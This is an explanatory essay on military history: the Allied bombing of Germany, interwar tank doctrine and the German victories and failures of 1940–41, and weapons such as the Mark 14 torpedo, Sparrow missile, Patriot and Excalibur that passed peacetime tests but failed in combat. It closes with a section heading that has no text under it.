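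American commanders thought they could avoid the problem by bombing in daylight. They expected heavily armed bombers flying in close formation to defend themselves without fighter escort, and their crews had bombed very accurately on practice ranges. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and 36 did not return. On 14 October, 228 attacked again and the Germans shot down 62. At October's loss rate, a crew would have had about a one in five chance of surviving five missions. The Americans stopped sending unescorted bombers so deep into Germany.

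These figures come from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, whose staff inspected German factories and captured records, and questioned thousands of Germans at the end of the war. Its summary reports appear in Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987). The survey found that the attacks on the ball-bearing industry had no measurable effect on essential war production, because the Germans used up stocks, redesigned equipment and dispersed the work. Over the whole war, only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

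City raids did lower German morale. People lost faith in victory and wanted the war to end, but most kept going to work, and the police state gave them no way to vote for peace. Douhet's reasoning had a serious gap here, since he assumed that miserable people could make their government surrender. Total German arms production kept rising until 1944. A wartime article in Time calculated that 90,000 to 150,000 tons of bombs in 90 days would smash the key German cities. Germany kept fighting after the Allies dropped 150,700 tons on it in 1943, though that was spread over the full year.

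### What the bombing did achieve

Defenders of the campaign reply that production figures leave out the resources Germany had to use to protect itself. It kept thousands of anti-aircraft guns and most of its fighters at home, when the army badly needed both in Russia. Repairing and dispersing the oil plants alone took as many as 350,000 workers. How much this weakened Germany is disputed. According to the survey, the diversion of labour did little harm for most of the war because German industry had spare workers and machines, but this reasoning does not apply to the guns and aircraft missing from the front.

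The case is stronger for 1944. Long-range American fighters began to escort the bombers, and German pilots who came up to stop them died faster than Germany could train replacements. According to German generals, their air force in France had only 80 aircraft fit to fly on the day of the Normandy landings. The bombers then attacked the plants that made fuel from coal, and the plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September. Attacks on railways and canals cut off the coal that powered the rest of the economy.

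The survey concluded that air power had been decisive in western Europe. Douhet had made a stronger claim, that bombers alone could win a war quickly, and advocates of precision munitions later revived a milder form of that idea. The largest synthetic oil plant, at Leuna, was back in partial production about ten days after the first raid, and it took 22 attacks over a year to hold it to an average of 9% of capacity. By the time the German economy collapsed, Allied armies were closing in from both sides, and Britain and the United States had lost almost 160,000 airmen.

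## Did the German victory of 1940 prove the theory of tank warfare?

Some officers wanted to drive through the trenches in tanks rather than fly over them, as Douhet's followers planned. In 1918 J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer of the British Tank Corps, proposed an attack for the following year that became known as Plan 1919. Fast tanks would head for the German headquarters while aircraft bombed road and supply centres. Fuller meant to leave the enemy's telephone lines intact so that frightened staffs would spread panic. Heavier tanks, infantry and artillery would then attack the front to a depth of about 10,000 yards, far enough to reach the German guns.

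The war ended before anyone could try this. The fast tank Fuller wanted, the Medium D, had suspension problems, and the British built only a few. His nearest evidence was the battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where the British attacked with 378 fighting tanks and broke into a strong German line. By that evening 179 tanks were out of action, 71 through breakdowns and 65 through enemy fire, and a German counter-attack soon recovered much of the ground. Tanks could evidently open a gap, but Cambrai gave little reason to think they could keep going once through it.

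### How the theories differed

Basil Liddell Hart, a former infantry officer who became a military journalist, shared Fuller's aim of paralysing the enemy's command but wanted infantry in armoured carriers to travel with the tanks. His influence is hard to judge because after 1945 he encouraged German generals to name him as their teacher. The English edition of Heinz Guderian's memoirs contains a paragraph thanking him that is not in the German edition.

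Guderian, the best-known German tank general, is himself the main source for the story that he was a lone visionary fighting conservative superiors, according to Pöhlmann's *Hitler’s Commander General Heinz Guderian and the Evolution of German Armoured Forces*. He had not experienced a tank attack in the First World War, and he worked with an able team under General Oswald Lutz. The peace treaty banned Germany from owning tanks, so the army practised with dummies, tested prototypes secretly in the Soviet Union and learned most from foreign books, including Fuller's.

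The main German contribution was the panzer division. The army formed the first three in October 1935, each with nearly 12,000 men. Motorised riflemen, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns accompanied the tanks, so that the whole division could move at about the same speed. It was supposed to break through, disrupt the enemy's command and open the way for the ordinary infantry behind it. The plan depended on an air force willing and able to support troops on the ground.

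Soviet officers, among them Mikhail Tukhachevsky, planned on a larger scale. In their theory of deep operations, aircraft and artillery would strike the enemy's reserves while infantry and slower tanks broke the front. Fast tank formations would then advance through the gap as paratroopers landed behind the enemy's lines. The officers expected to need several such operations in succession, because a great power's army was too big to destroy in one. At manoeuvres near Kiev in 1935, the Red Army used about a thousand tanks and dropped more than a thousand paratroopers. Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot in 1937, and his purge of the army removed many of the officers who understood the theory.

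The French army based its theory on its own victory in 1918. Passmore (2026) writes in *Au contact* that the army's 1921 instructions set out a "methodical doctrine" with firm control from above. Artillery was to conquer ground, and infantry was to occupy it in short bounds with tanks in support. If the enemy broke in, commanders had to seal the breach before counter-attacking. Revised instructions in 1936 allowed more initiative but kept much of the method. Commanders could direct such slow battles by field telephone and courier, and Small Wars Journal reports that the army spent only 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939.

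France did not neglect tanks. Weapons and Warfare, a website that reprints passages from military history books, says France formed a mechanised cavalry division with 240 armoured vehicles in 1933, two years before the first panzer divisions. In July 1939 the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, called this type of division "more fortunate than the Panzer division". France also planned heavier armoured divisions, but Weapons and Warfare describes a 1939 manual that required them to advance from one set objective to the next under tight control, relying on other units' artillery. The first two of these heavier divisions began training only in February 1940.

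### What the trials tested

Britain tested the new ideas early, exercising its Experimental Mechanised Force on Salisbury Plain from May 1927. Papers Past's *War of the Future*, a newspaper report from that August, lists 45 tanks, four more with wireless equipment, 20 armoured cars and about eight tankettes for crews of one or two. Papers Past's *Terrors of Modern War*, a cable printed in newspapers the same month, gives the number of tanks as 200 and describes monsters "carrying all before them". Ernest Swinton, one of the people behind the first tanks, watched the exercises. Papers Past's *Mechanised Warfare* reports his conclusion that on flat, open country tanks would do the actual fighting, and that infantry and cavalry would be useless there until one side had lost all its machines. Liddell Hart (1927), who campaigned for tanks, also reported on the exercises, in *Mechanised war, battle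 effect of the tanks* for the Daily Telegraph.

The exercises helped the army learn how to move and control a column of very different vehicles. They were poor evidence for Swinton's conclusion because nobody was firing live shells at the tanks. The army disbanded the force in 1929.

Tanks came under real gunfire in the Spanish Civil War. Soviet T-26 tanks with 45-millimetre guns easily beat the German tanks there, which had only machine guns. But anti-tank guns destroyed many tanks that had outrun their infantry, and many French officers concluded that anti-tank guns had gained the advantage over tanks. Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded Soviet tanks in Spain, argued against large tank formations. In November 1939 the Red Army decided to break up its tank corps, which it thought too large and clumsy, according to WW2 Clash's *State of the Opposing Land Armies*. The brigade became its largest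 armoured unit.

This was a misreading, because nobody had used a tank division in Spain. Both sides sent tanks forward in small numbers, with few radios and little practice working with infantry. The fighting was a fair test of armour plate and guns, and Pöhlmann thinks it gave the Germans a last chance to correct weaknesses. But the fighting could not show what a few hundred tanks would do together with their own riflemen, artillery and aircraft.

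### The armies of May 1940

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940 with about 2,445 tanks and 7,400 guns. France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands had about 3,400 tanks and 14,000 guns. Counts vary, but Pöhlmann agrees that the Germans had neither more tanks nor better ones. Their clearest material advantage was in aircraft at the front. According to figures in Chris Intel Corner's *WWII Myths* (2012), a blog post on the panzer divisions, 57% of the German tanks were Panzer Is and IIs, which were hardly fit for front-line use.

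| Tank | Gun | Thickest armour | Men in the turret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panzer II (German) | 20 mm | About 15 mm on most | 1 |
| Panzer III (German) | 37 mm | 30 mm | 3 |
| Somua S35 (French) | 47 mm | 47 mm | 1 |
| Char B1 bis (French) | 75 mm in the hull, 47 mm in the turret | 60 mm | 1 |

French tanks appear to have had better armour and guns, but a French commander who was alone in his turret had to load, aim and fire the gun while watching the battle and directing his driver. Nearly every German tank had at least a radio receiver. Most French tanks had no radio, so their commanders signalled with flags or got out to talk. These differences mattered most when a plan went wrong and a unit needed new orders quickly.

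Only ten of the 141 German divisions in the west were panzer divisions. Most of the others marched on foot, and horses pulled their guns and supplies. If the Allies had stopped those ten, the rest of the army could have done little more than the German army of 1914 could.

### Where the attack could have failed

Germany's plan at the start of 1940 would probably have led to a much harder battle. Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, intended to send the main force through central Belgium, where the French and British expected it. On 10 January an aircraft carrying an officer with papers for the attack landed in Belgium by mistake. The Germans kept revising the plan and gave more weight to the south, though historians dispute how much the lost papers influenced the changes. Erich von Manstein, a staff officer, wanted the main blow to go through the Ardennes, a hilly forest with poor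 roads. His superiors moved him to another post, but on 17 February he put his case to Hitler. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* quotes the historian Günter Roth, who credits Hitler's intervention for the change and notes that Halder had at first opposed it.

Gamelin made the new German plan more dangerous to France. He intended to meet the Germans on the river Dyle in Belgium, and in March he assigned the French Seventh Army, until then his main reserve, to race to Breda in the Netherlands. HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* calls these two advances brilliant manoeuvres for the wrong side, because they took the best Allied troops past the main German force. If the Seventh Army had stayed near Reims, it could have counter-attacked towards Sedan. Churchill recalled asking Gamelin on 16 May where the reserve was and learning that there was none.

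The Germans then nearly blocked their own advance with traffic. The leading group had to move about 41,000 vehicles along four roads through the Ardennes, and the jams stretched back some 150 miles. Allied aircraft could have done great damage to the columns, but Allied commanders were watching Belgium. *The Chieftain's Hatch*, a history column from the games company behind World of Tanks, cites the offensive as one that was long thought masterly but no longer looks so well planned.

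French generals had some warning. In 1938 General Gaston Prételat ran a map exercise in which the Germans reached the river Meuse in 60 hours, close to the time they actually took. Gamelin thought the exercise too pessimistic. The French expected the Germans to pause at the river for about a week while they brought up heavy artillery, which would have given reserves time to arrive. Prételat's judgment was not obviously reliable, however. Passmore reports that he also persuaded the army to reopen an enquiry into detecting troop movements with pendulums.

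On 13 May the Germans crossed the Meuse at Sedan without waiting for their artillery. Aircraft bombed the French positions for most of the day, and then infantry and engineers paddled across in rubber boats. French fire destroyed 81 of one division's 96 boats. Elsewhere small groups of assault troops got across and worked their way from bunker to bunker, using tactics much like those Biddle calls the modern system. That evening French gunners fled on a false report that German tanks were behind them, although the first tanks crossed only during the night. The French counter-attack did not start until the next morning, when it met German tanks.

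Halder had instructed against an immediate breakout from Guderian's bridgehead, but on 14 May Guderian turned most of his force west, leaving a long, open flank. Weapons and Warfare calls this the decisive moment and says that the German high command had temporarily lost control of the battle. German tanks reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

### Luck and method

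Frieser (2013), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in German in 1995 as an official history, argues that neither German victory nor French defeat was inevitable. Blitzkrieg, or "lightning war", usually means quick victory by tanks and aircraft. The Few Good Men's *The Blitzkrieg Legend by Karl-Heinz Frieser*, a forum post, quotes him as saying that he first believed Germany had planned the campaign as a Blitzkrieg, the view in nearly all of some 1,500 books and essays he had read. He came to think Germany had improvised it. *The war in the West, 1939–1940* (2015), a chapter in a Cambridge history, also rejects the idea that Hitler had designed the German economy for such wars.

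But Germany won through preparation as well as luck. In *Strange Victory* (2000), Ernest May stresses that German staff officers had tested the Ardennes plan in war games, where an intelligence officer playing the French commanders made them react slowly. This was a good forecast of how that particular opponent would behave. Allied intelligence had plenty of clues about the Ardennes, but Allied commanders had no comparable habit of asking how the enemy might surprise them. May argues that the Allies lost because they judged badly, and that they too had been overconfident.

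Robert Doughty's work on the French army also points to causes other than luck. The French doctrine of methodical battle relied on having time to collect information, issue orders and line up artillery, and the French did not have that time at Sedan. German troops also forced crossings of the Meuse at Dinant and Monthermé, so the result did not depend on one stretch of river. In June the French defended the Somme and the Aisne in greater depth and often fought hard. They still lost within weeks, though they had entered these battles without their best formations.

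According to Passmore, historians have come to credit the breakthrough less to the tank and more to the skill of German assault infantry and engineers. He illustrates the change with two of Doughty's books, from 1985 and 1990. He also warns against judging the whole French army by an unequal fight on the Meuse. French and German patrols had fought on more equal terms along the frontier the previous winter, and he thinks historians have exaggerated the French defeats in those clashes.

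The victory therefore supported a narrower theory than the one many people drew from it. The narrow theory was that panzer divisions with strong air support could ruin a large modern army if they surprised it, crossed a short distance and met no reserve. The victory was only weak evidence for the broader theory, that they would ruin any army anywhere. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an officer at first thought the two theories equally likely, and that victory in France was 90% likely under the broad theory and 60% likely under the narrow one. After the victory, he should have raised his probability for the broad theory from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. He had good reason to think better of tanks, but almost no evidence of how they would perform where the narrow theory's conditions did not hold.

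### Planning for Russia

On 21 July 1940, a month after the French armistice, Hitler asked the army to plan a campaign against the Soviet Union. The US Department of the Army's *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955) traces the planning using German records and accounts by former generals. These generals, including Halder, had reason to blame Hitler, but much of what they reported reflects badly on themselves.

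Hitler allowed five months, starting in May 1941, for the campaign against the Soviet Union. On 5 August 1940 General Erich Marcks submitted a plan that would take 9 to 17 weeks. He expected the infantry to need three weeks to cover the first 250 miles and another two to four to cross the belt of forests and rivers. If the Red Army was beaten by then, a few mobile divisions could seize Moscow and Leningrad in one or two weeks, but if it could still resist, capturing the cities would take three to six weeks. The final pursuit to the Volga would take another two to four. Marcks wrote that the whole campaign would depend on the success of the armoured thrusts.

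In December the chiefs of staff of the army groups and armies met and cut the estimate to eight to ten weeks. Yet days earlier General Friedrich Paulus had tested the army's plan in a war game, which showed that German forces would hardly be strong enough to spread out across Russia, which widens towards the east, if the Red Army could keep fighting. According to the Department of the Army study, most officers did not expect the Red Army to be able to do so. On 18 December Hitler ordered the armed forces to prepare to crush the Soviet Union "in a lightning campaign", even before the war with Britain was over.

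Other people warned Hitler or his staff. Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, wanted to defeat Britain first and said that nobody could predict where a Russian war would end. Ernst Koestring, the military attaché in Moscow, told Marcks that taking the city would not decide the war, because the Soviet Union had so much industry beyond the Urals. Staff officers discussed serious fuel problems, and the army's economic experts warned that Germany would profit from a longer war only if it solved its transport problems.

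Distance was the main supply problem. Guderian's tanks had driven about 150 miles from Sedan to the coast, but Moscow was about 600 miles from the frontier. Soviet railways used a wider gauge, so German engineers had to convert the tracks, and until then trucks had to carry supplies from the railhead to the troops. A truck that carries three tons and covers 100 miles a day can deliver an average of 1.5 tons a day to troops 100 miles from the railhead, but only half a ton a day to troops 300 miles away. Weapons and Warfare adds that in the west tanks had refuelled at local filling stations. Russia had few of these, and its petrol was poor enough to endanger overworked engines.

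Hitler also wanted more panzer divisions than German factories could properly equip, so the army doubled their number by taking tanks from the old ones. Guderian later complained that this halved each division's tank strength. Chris Intel Corner disputes this with the following figures:

| | France, 1940 | Soviet Union, 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Panzer divisions in the attack | 10 | 17 |
| Tanks in them | 2,582 | 3,266 |
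| Average per division | 258 | 192 |
| Share that were Panzer Is and IIs | 57% | 27% |

Panzerworld's *Barbarossa, 1941* gives nearly the same average for 1941, 191 tanks per division, and puts the weakest division at 143. WW2 Clash's *Ground War. TO&Es of Large Units* gives an average of 206 and says the smaller division probably worked better than its predecessors. The loss was certainly less serious than Guderian claimed. Without the Panzer Is and IIs, the average number of tanks in a division rose from about 111 to about 140. But the army now had to spread these divisions over a much wider front. Weapons and Warfare describes how one main thrust became three, none with enough forces for its task.

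Germany invaded on 22 June 1941 and destroyed several Soviet armies near the frontier. Ten weeks later, on 31 August, the Germans had not taken Leningrad, Kiev or Moscow. Even Marcks's longest estimate for the campaign would have ended on 19 October, after the good season, which he had expected to end in mid-October. The attack on Moscow stopped in early December, and the Red Army counter-attacked. Pöhlmann thinks Guderian's methods had worked only while the German army had the advantage of surprise and fought weaker opponents. Frieser, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, calls the French campaign an improvised but successful Blitzkrieg and the Russian campaign a planned but unsuccessful one.

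### Would Hitler have attacked without the victory in France?

The generals' change of mind is good evidence that the victory altered the army's judgement. In the autumn of 1939 several of them, including Halder, had thought an attack on France so likely to fail that they discussed removing Hitler. A year later the same men planned to defeat the Soviet Union, a much larger country, in ten weeks, with little open dissent. Contempt for the Red Army also played a part, since it had fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40 and the purges had damaged its leadership. British and American intelligence had no reason to take pride in the German victory, but they also expected a Soviet defeat within weeks or months. Their estimate owed much to Finland and the purges, but the fall of France had made such a quick collapse easier to believe.

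Hitler also had political reasons for the invasion. He considered war with the Soviet Union inevitable, preferred to fight it soon, and believed that Britain was holding out partly in the hope of Soviet help. Van Creveld, in *The German Attack on the USSR*, quotes him telling officers in December 1940 that Russia would decide "the hegemony of Europe". By Lieber's argument, such motives might have been enough on their own to lead him to invade. But the German government still had to believe that it could win before the winter, with Britain undefeated behind it, and the victory in France was the best evidence for that belief.

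Hitler's later remarks conflict on whether he would have gone to war had he known how many tanks the Soviet Union had. Guderian wrote that in August 1941 Hitler told him he would probably not have started the war if he had believed Guderian's figures for Soviet tanks. This story flatters Guderian, and only his memoirs support it. In June 1942 a Finnish sound engineer secretly recorded Hitler telling Marshal Mannerheim, the Finnish commander, that he had had no idea how many tanks the Soviet Union had, but would have attacked anyway because he had no choice. The recording is much better evidence of what Hitler said, though he was speaking to an ally he needed to keep in the war. Over-confidence in the panzer divisions thus explains the generals' consent better than it explains Hitler's wish to attack.

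## What do peacetime tests show? Weapons that failed in first combat

German generals planning the attack on Russia drew heavily on a single campaign, in France. Officers who test a weapon in peacetime also have few results to go on, but they can use a simple formula to work out how little a short run of successes proves.

Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction *f* of its uses. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If that chance is below 5%, a tester can fairly rule out so high a failure rate, because such a bad weapon would seldom produce such a clean record. The worst rate that the tester cannot rule out is

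*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a weapon succeeds in both of its first two trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Ten successes without a failure lower that limit to 26%, and it takes 59 to lower it to 5%. Few armed forces can afford 59 realistic trials of an expensive weapon. The same limits apply to trials of AI-enabled drones and boats.

The formula treats the trials as a random sample of the shots the weapon will fire in war. If targets in battle turn sharply or the enemy jams the guidance, even a thousand successes on a range without those conditions put no upper limit on the weapon's failure rate under them. Ten shots by one crew on one calm morning may also provide little more evidence than a single shot, because whatever helped one would have helped the others.

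### The Mark 14 torpedo

In December 1941 the Mark 14 was the US Navy's standard submarine torpedo. Its exploder had two triggers. One sensed a ship's magnetism as the torpedo passed underneath, where an explosion could break the keel. The other went off when the torpedo struck the hull.

According to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, the Navy tried the magnetic trigger with live torpedoes on only one day before the war. On 26 May 1926 it fired two at an old submarine off Newport, Rhode Island. One passed underneath without exploding, and the other blew the submarine in two. The formula above applies only to records without failures, but a similar calculation, allowing a 5% chance of error at each end, puts the failure rate between about 3% and 97%. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, attributes the exploder's failure largely to peacetime cost-cutting, and also to excessive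 secrecy and poor communication between the torpedo station and the fleet.

In the first month of the war, the submarine Sargo fired 13 torpedoes and hit nothing, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*. Charles Lockwood, who took command of the submarines in Australia in May 1942, wanted to find out whether the torpedoes were running too deep. In June his men hung a large fishing net across a bay, and a submarine fired three unarmed torpedoes at it, weighted to match live ones. Two torpedoes set to run at 10 feet went through the net at 25 and 18 feet. The third, set to run on the surface, went through at 11 feet, according to Weapons and Warfare.

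The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for the torpedo, objected to Lockwood's crude method, but its own tests confirmed his result. In August it accepted that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep. One cause was that practice torpedoes carried dummy warheads lighter than the real ones, so years of practice shots had tested a lighter torpedo than the one submarines took to war. The Bureau had already had a hint of the problem in January 1942, when, according to the Naval Submarine League, it acknowledged that an older torpedo, the Mark 10, ran four feet too deep.

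Correcting the depth did not fix the magnetic trigger, which sometimes fired too early and sometimes not at all. The earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, so a trigger that worked in American waters could fail in the Pacific, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. Many captains left port with the trigger switched on, as ordered, and switched it off once out of sight of land. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* dates the official order to switch it off to 24 June 1943.

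The remaining fault was in the contact trigger. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa found a large Japanese tanker, the Tonan Maru No. 3, moving slowly and without an escort. HistoryNet reports that the crew heard the first four torpedoes hit the hull, but none exploded. Defense Media Network counts eleven duds in the whole attack, under nearly perfect conditions. In August Lockwood's crews fired live torpedoes at an undersea cliff and recovered the duds for study. The firing mechanism tended to bend when a torpedo struck squarely and was more likely to work after a glancing blow, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. The Navy corrected the trigger in September 1943, 21 months after the Sargo's patrol.

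The three faults took so long to find partly because each made the others harder to detect. If, for example, each fault had spoiled half the shots that were otherwise good, only one shot in eight would have succeeded. Fixing one fault would have raised this to one in four. Most shots would still have failed, so senior officers, who blamed poor seamanship, could have continued to blame the crews.

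The German navy had made much the same mistakes, so the trouble was not limited to one American office. Off Norway in April 1940, its submarines repeatedly attacked British ships with torpedoes that ran too deep, exploded early or did not explode.

### Sparrow and Sidewinder over Vietnam

The US Air Force and Navy armed their F-4 Phantom fighter with two kinds of guided missile and, at first, no gun. The Sparrow homed on radar waves that the fighter bounced off its target, so the crew had to keep the radar on the target until the missile arrived. The Sidewinder homed on the heat of a jet's exhaust, so the pilot had to fire it from within a narrow cone behind the enemy. He also could not be turning hard when he fired.

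*All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2015) explains that both services expected to fight formations of Soviet bombers, so they mostly tested the missiles against targets that flew high and straight. Test reports predicted that 71% of Sparrows and 68% of Sidewinders would hit. The Air Force learned little from its own 1964 trial of the F-4C, its version of the fighter. It planned 46 Sparrow shots but launched only four Sparrows and no Sidewinders, and the scoring equipment failed on every launch. The evaluators still wrote that the fighter's ability to deliver such weapons was "somewhat apparent".

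Over North Vietnam, the F-4s met small Soviet-built MiG fighters that could turn sharply and fly low, where echoes from the ground confused the radar. Between 23 April and 11 May 1966, F-4C crews tried to fire 16 Sparrows. Three never left the aircraft, and only one brought down a MiG. The Sidewinder did better that April and May, when 28% of 21 shots hit. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, an article on the website of the Washington think tank CSBA, reports that 27 of 340 Sparrows (8%) and 29 of 187 Sidewinders (16%) hit during the bombing campaign of 1965–68.

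The rules of engagement explain part of the shortfall. Crews usually had to see an aircraft before firing, to avoid shooting down their own side, and this kept them from using the Sparrow at long range. But Air Force investigators also found that four Sparrows fired under ideal conditions had missed for no apparent reason.

Captain Frank Ault led a wider inquiry for the Navy. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) gives his team's findings, breaking a Sparrow shot into steps and comparing the success rate at each step in three settings.

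| Step | New missiles in production tests | Practice shoots in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missile and the fighter's radar and computer work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| The missile's motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| The crew does its part correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| The fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| All steps succeed | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The largest fall, from 57% to 23%, happened before combat. Missiles and radars that had undergone ordinary handling and maintenance were much less reliable than new ones, and practice shoots at home were enough to reveal this. The rate dropped further in combat, mainly because crews made more mistakes. If they had done as well in combat as in practice, the overall rate would still have been only about 18%. NDU Press (2020) stresses that the report found no single cause, though it attributed many of the problems to poor training and called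 for a new training programme.

Senior officers had strong confidence in the missiles. Fino quotes General William Momyer as claiming that "all the missiles work", and in the early 1960s Momyer had told a colonel that the F-4 would get a gun over his dead body. There was already evidence against this view, since the Falcon, the Air Force's own missile, had intercepted its target in only 7 of 48 launches in 1956. Many pilots also still trusted the missiles after the first disappointments, and one argued in 1966 that anybody close enough to use a gun had already made a mistake. Others changed their minds, and by May 1967 F-4s from Da Nang, in South Vietnam, were carrying guns slung underneath. The officer behind the change had needed approval from Momyer, who by then commanded American tactical air operations in the region.

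The missiles performed poorly until the end of the war. *Air-to-Air missile reliability problems during the air war over North Vietnam* (Duddy, 2025) says that modest design changes did little to help, and CSBA gives hit rates of 11% for the Sparrow and 19% for the Sidewinder in 1972–73. Yet F-4C crews shot down 14 MiGs and lost four aircraft to them in the fighter's first 18 months of combat. A planner who trusted the 71% forecast would have greatly overestimated the missile, but would still have been right that the fighter could beat its opponents.

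### Patriot in the Gulf War

The US Army intended the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. It expected crews to move the system often and run it for only a few hours at each site. Nobody had fired a Patriot at a Scud ballistic missile before the 1991 Gulf War. In that war, the Army used it against Iraqi Scuds, which flew at about Mach 5, and kept the batteries in fixed positions for days.

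On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. The Army later lowered its claimed success rate to about 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. A congressional audit in September 1992 found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The Army had collected too little data to show how many of the others had succeeded or failed. Many Scuds broke up as they fell, so a crew that saw a Patriot explode beside one could not be sure that it had destroyed the warhead.

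GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) helps explain why the data were missing. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders, and the data they sent revealed a fault in the Patriot's clock.

The fault worked as follows:

1. After spotting a Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and looked only inside a small area there, called the range gate.
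2. To make the prediction, the computer needed the time. Its clock counted tenths of a second from when the system was switched on, and the computer converted the count into seconds.
3. One tenth is an endless fraction in binary, as one third is in decimals. The computer could store only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count.
4. In 100 hours the clock made 3.6 million counts, and the error grew to about 0.34 seconds.

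Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* describes how the Patriot's timing error grew in proportion to the time on its clock. The error was only about one millionth of that time, but a Scud travels more than half a kilometre in a third of a second.

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres | 20% |
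| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres | About 250% |

The 20% shift comes from the Israeli data, and the other percentages assume that the shift grows steadily. Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At that lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still more than four times that limit.

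The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time, and did not work out when the error would become dangerous. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to fire at a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The corrected software arrived the next day.

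The Army found and corrected the fault within about two weeks, far faster than the Navy dealt with its torpedo, but its public explanation took longer. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported the Army's conclusion about three months after the attack.

### Excalibur in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell guided by GPS. American troops had used it in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy could not seriously jam GPS, so it was still untested against an opponent like Russia. A jammer drowns out the faint satellite signals with noise. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, explains that a receiver usually needs a clear view of at least four satellites. The receiver may be able to ignore signals from the jammer's direction and use satellites elsewhere in the sky, but several jammers in different places can defeat this.

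Newspapers obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of how the shell performed. Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, says they covered nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. At 55% a gun crew needs about two shells for each hit, and at 6% it needs about 17, which leaves little reason to buy an expensive shell. The Washington Post's report, carried by the Sun Journal, says the study included a warning that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that observers did not see many of them land, so the 6% is uncertain. Even so, two artillery commanders cited in The Japan Times (2024) said Ukraine had stopped using the weapons.

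Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes Daniel Patt, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, who described a steeper decline. He told Congress that the hit rate had fallen from 70% to 6% in six weeks, and that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The two-week estimate may be useful as a warning, but it is hardly a measured constant, and the figures from the Ukrainian assessments do not support so fast a fall in the hit rate.

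Other guided weapons fared better under jamming. Guidance kits for bombs, known as JDAMs, became less accurate within weeks of their arrival in February 2023. The manufacturer sent an improved version in May, but Russia adapted again. The hit rate reached a low in July, though it was above 60% for much of the year. Nearly 90% of the small bombs called GBU-39s hit their targets when dropped from aircraft, but a version that Ukraine launched from the ground was ineffective. The results thus depended on the whole system and how troops used it, as well as on the guidance.

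A Ukrainian official said Washington had not responded to the complaints about Excalibur, while an American official said the Pentagon had expected some jamming and sometimes supplied solutions within days. Both officials had reason to favor their own accounts. The Ukrainians had reason to stress the failures because they were openly trying to draw attention to what their army needed.

### Which trials would have revealed the faults

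| Fault | What the trials left out | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 ran too deep | The weight of a live warhead | A few shots through a net |
| Magnetic trigger failed | More than two live shots, and distant waters | Live shots in the Pacific |
| Contact trigger failed | Square hits on a hard target | Shots at a cliff |
| Sparrow missed | Small, turning targets and ordinary stocks | Fleet crews firing older missiles at agile targets |
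| Patriot lost the Scud | Long periods of running | Leaving the computer on for a day |
| Excalibur lost accuracy | Strong jamming that kept changing | Jamming trials, but only in part |

People may have trusted the torpedo's triggers because there were too few trials, but the other faults were missed mainly because the test conditions were unrealistic. A single long run would have revealed the Patriot's clock error, which more short runs would have missed. A wider GAO review of American defence software found that programmes often tested with inaccurate models or never tested the whole system together.

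Enemy countermeasures are harder to allow for in advance. Testers can build a jammer as strong as any they know of, though the American auditors' 1988 review showed that they do not always do so. But a trial against an existing jammer is little help in predicting how a weapon will perform against later ones. Excalibur had no fixed failure rate that testers could have estimated, because Russian troops kept changing their jamming.

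The testers' own interests delayed the discovery of some of these faults, though they did not cause them. The Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for the torpedo and also judged complaints about it. Without lying, it could delay the discovery of a fault by demanding stronger proof from a critic who tested the torpedo with a fishing net than it had from its own two test shots in 1926.

### How the belief survived combat

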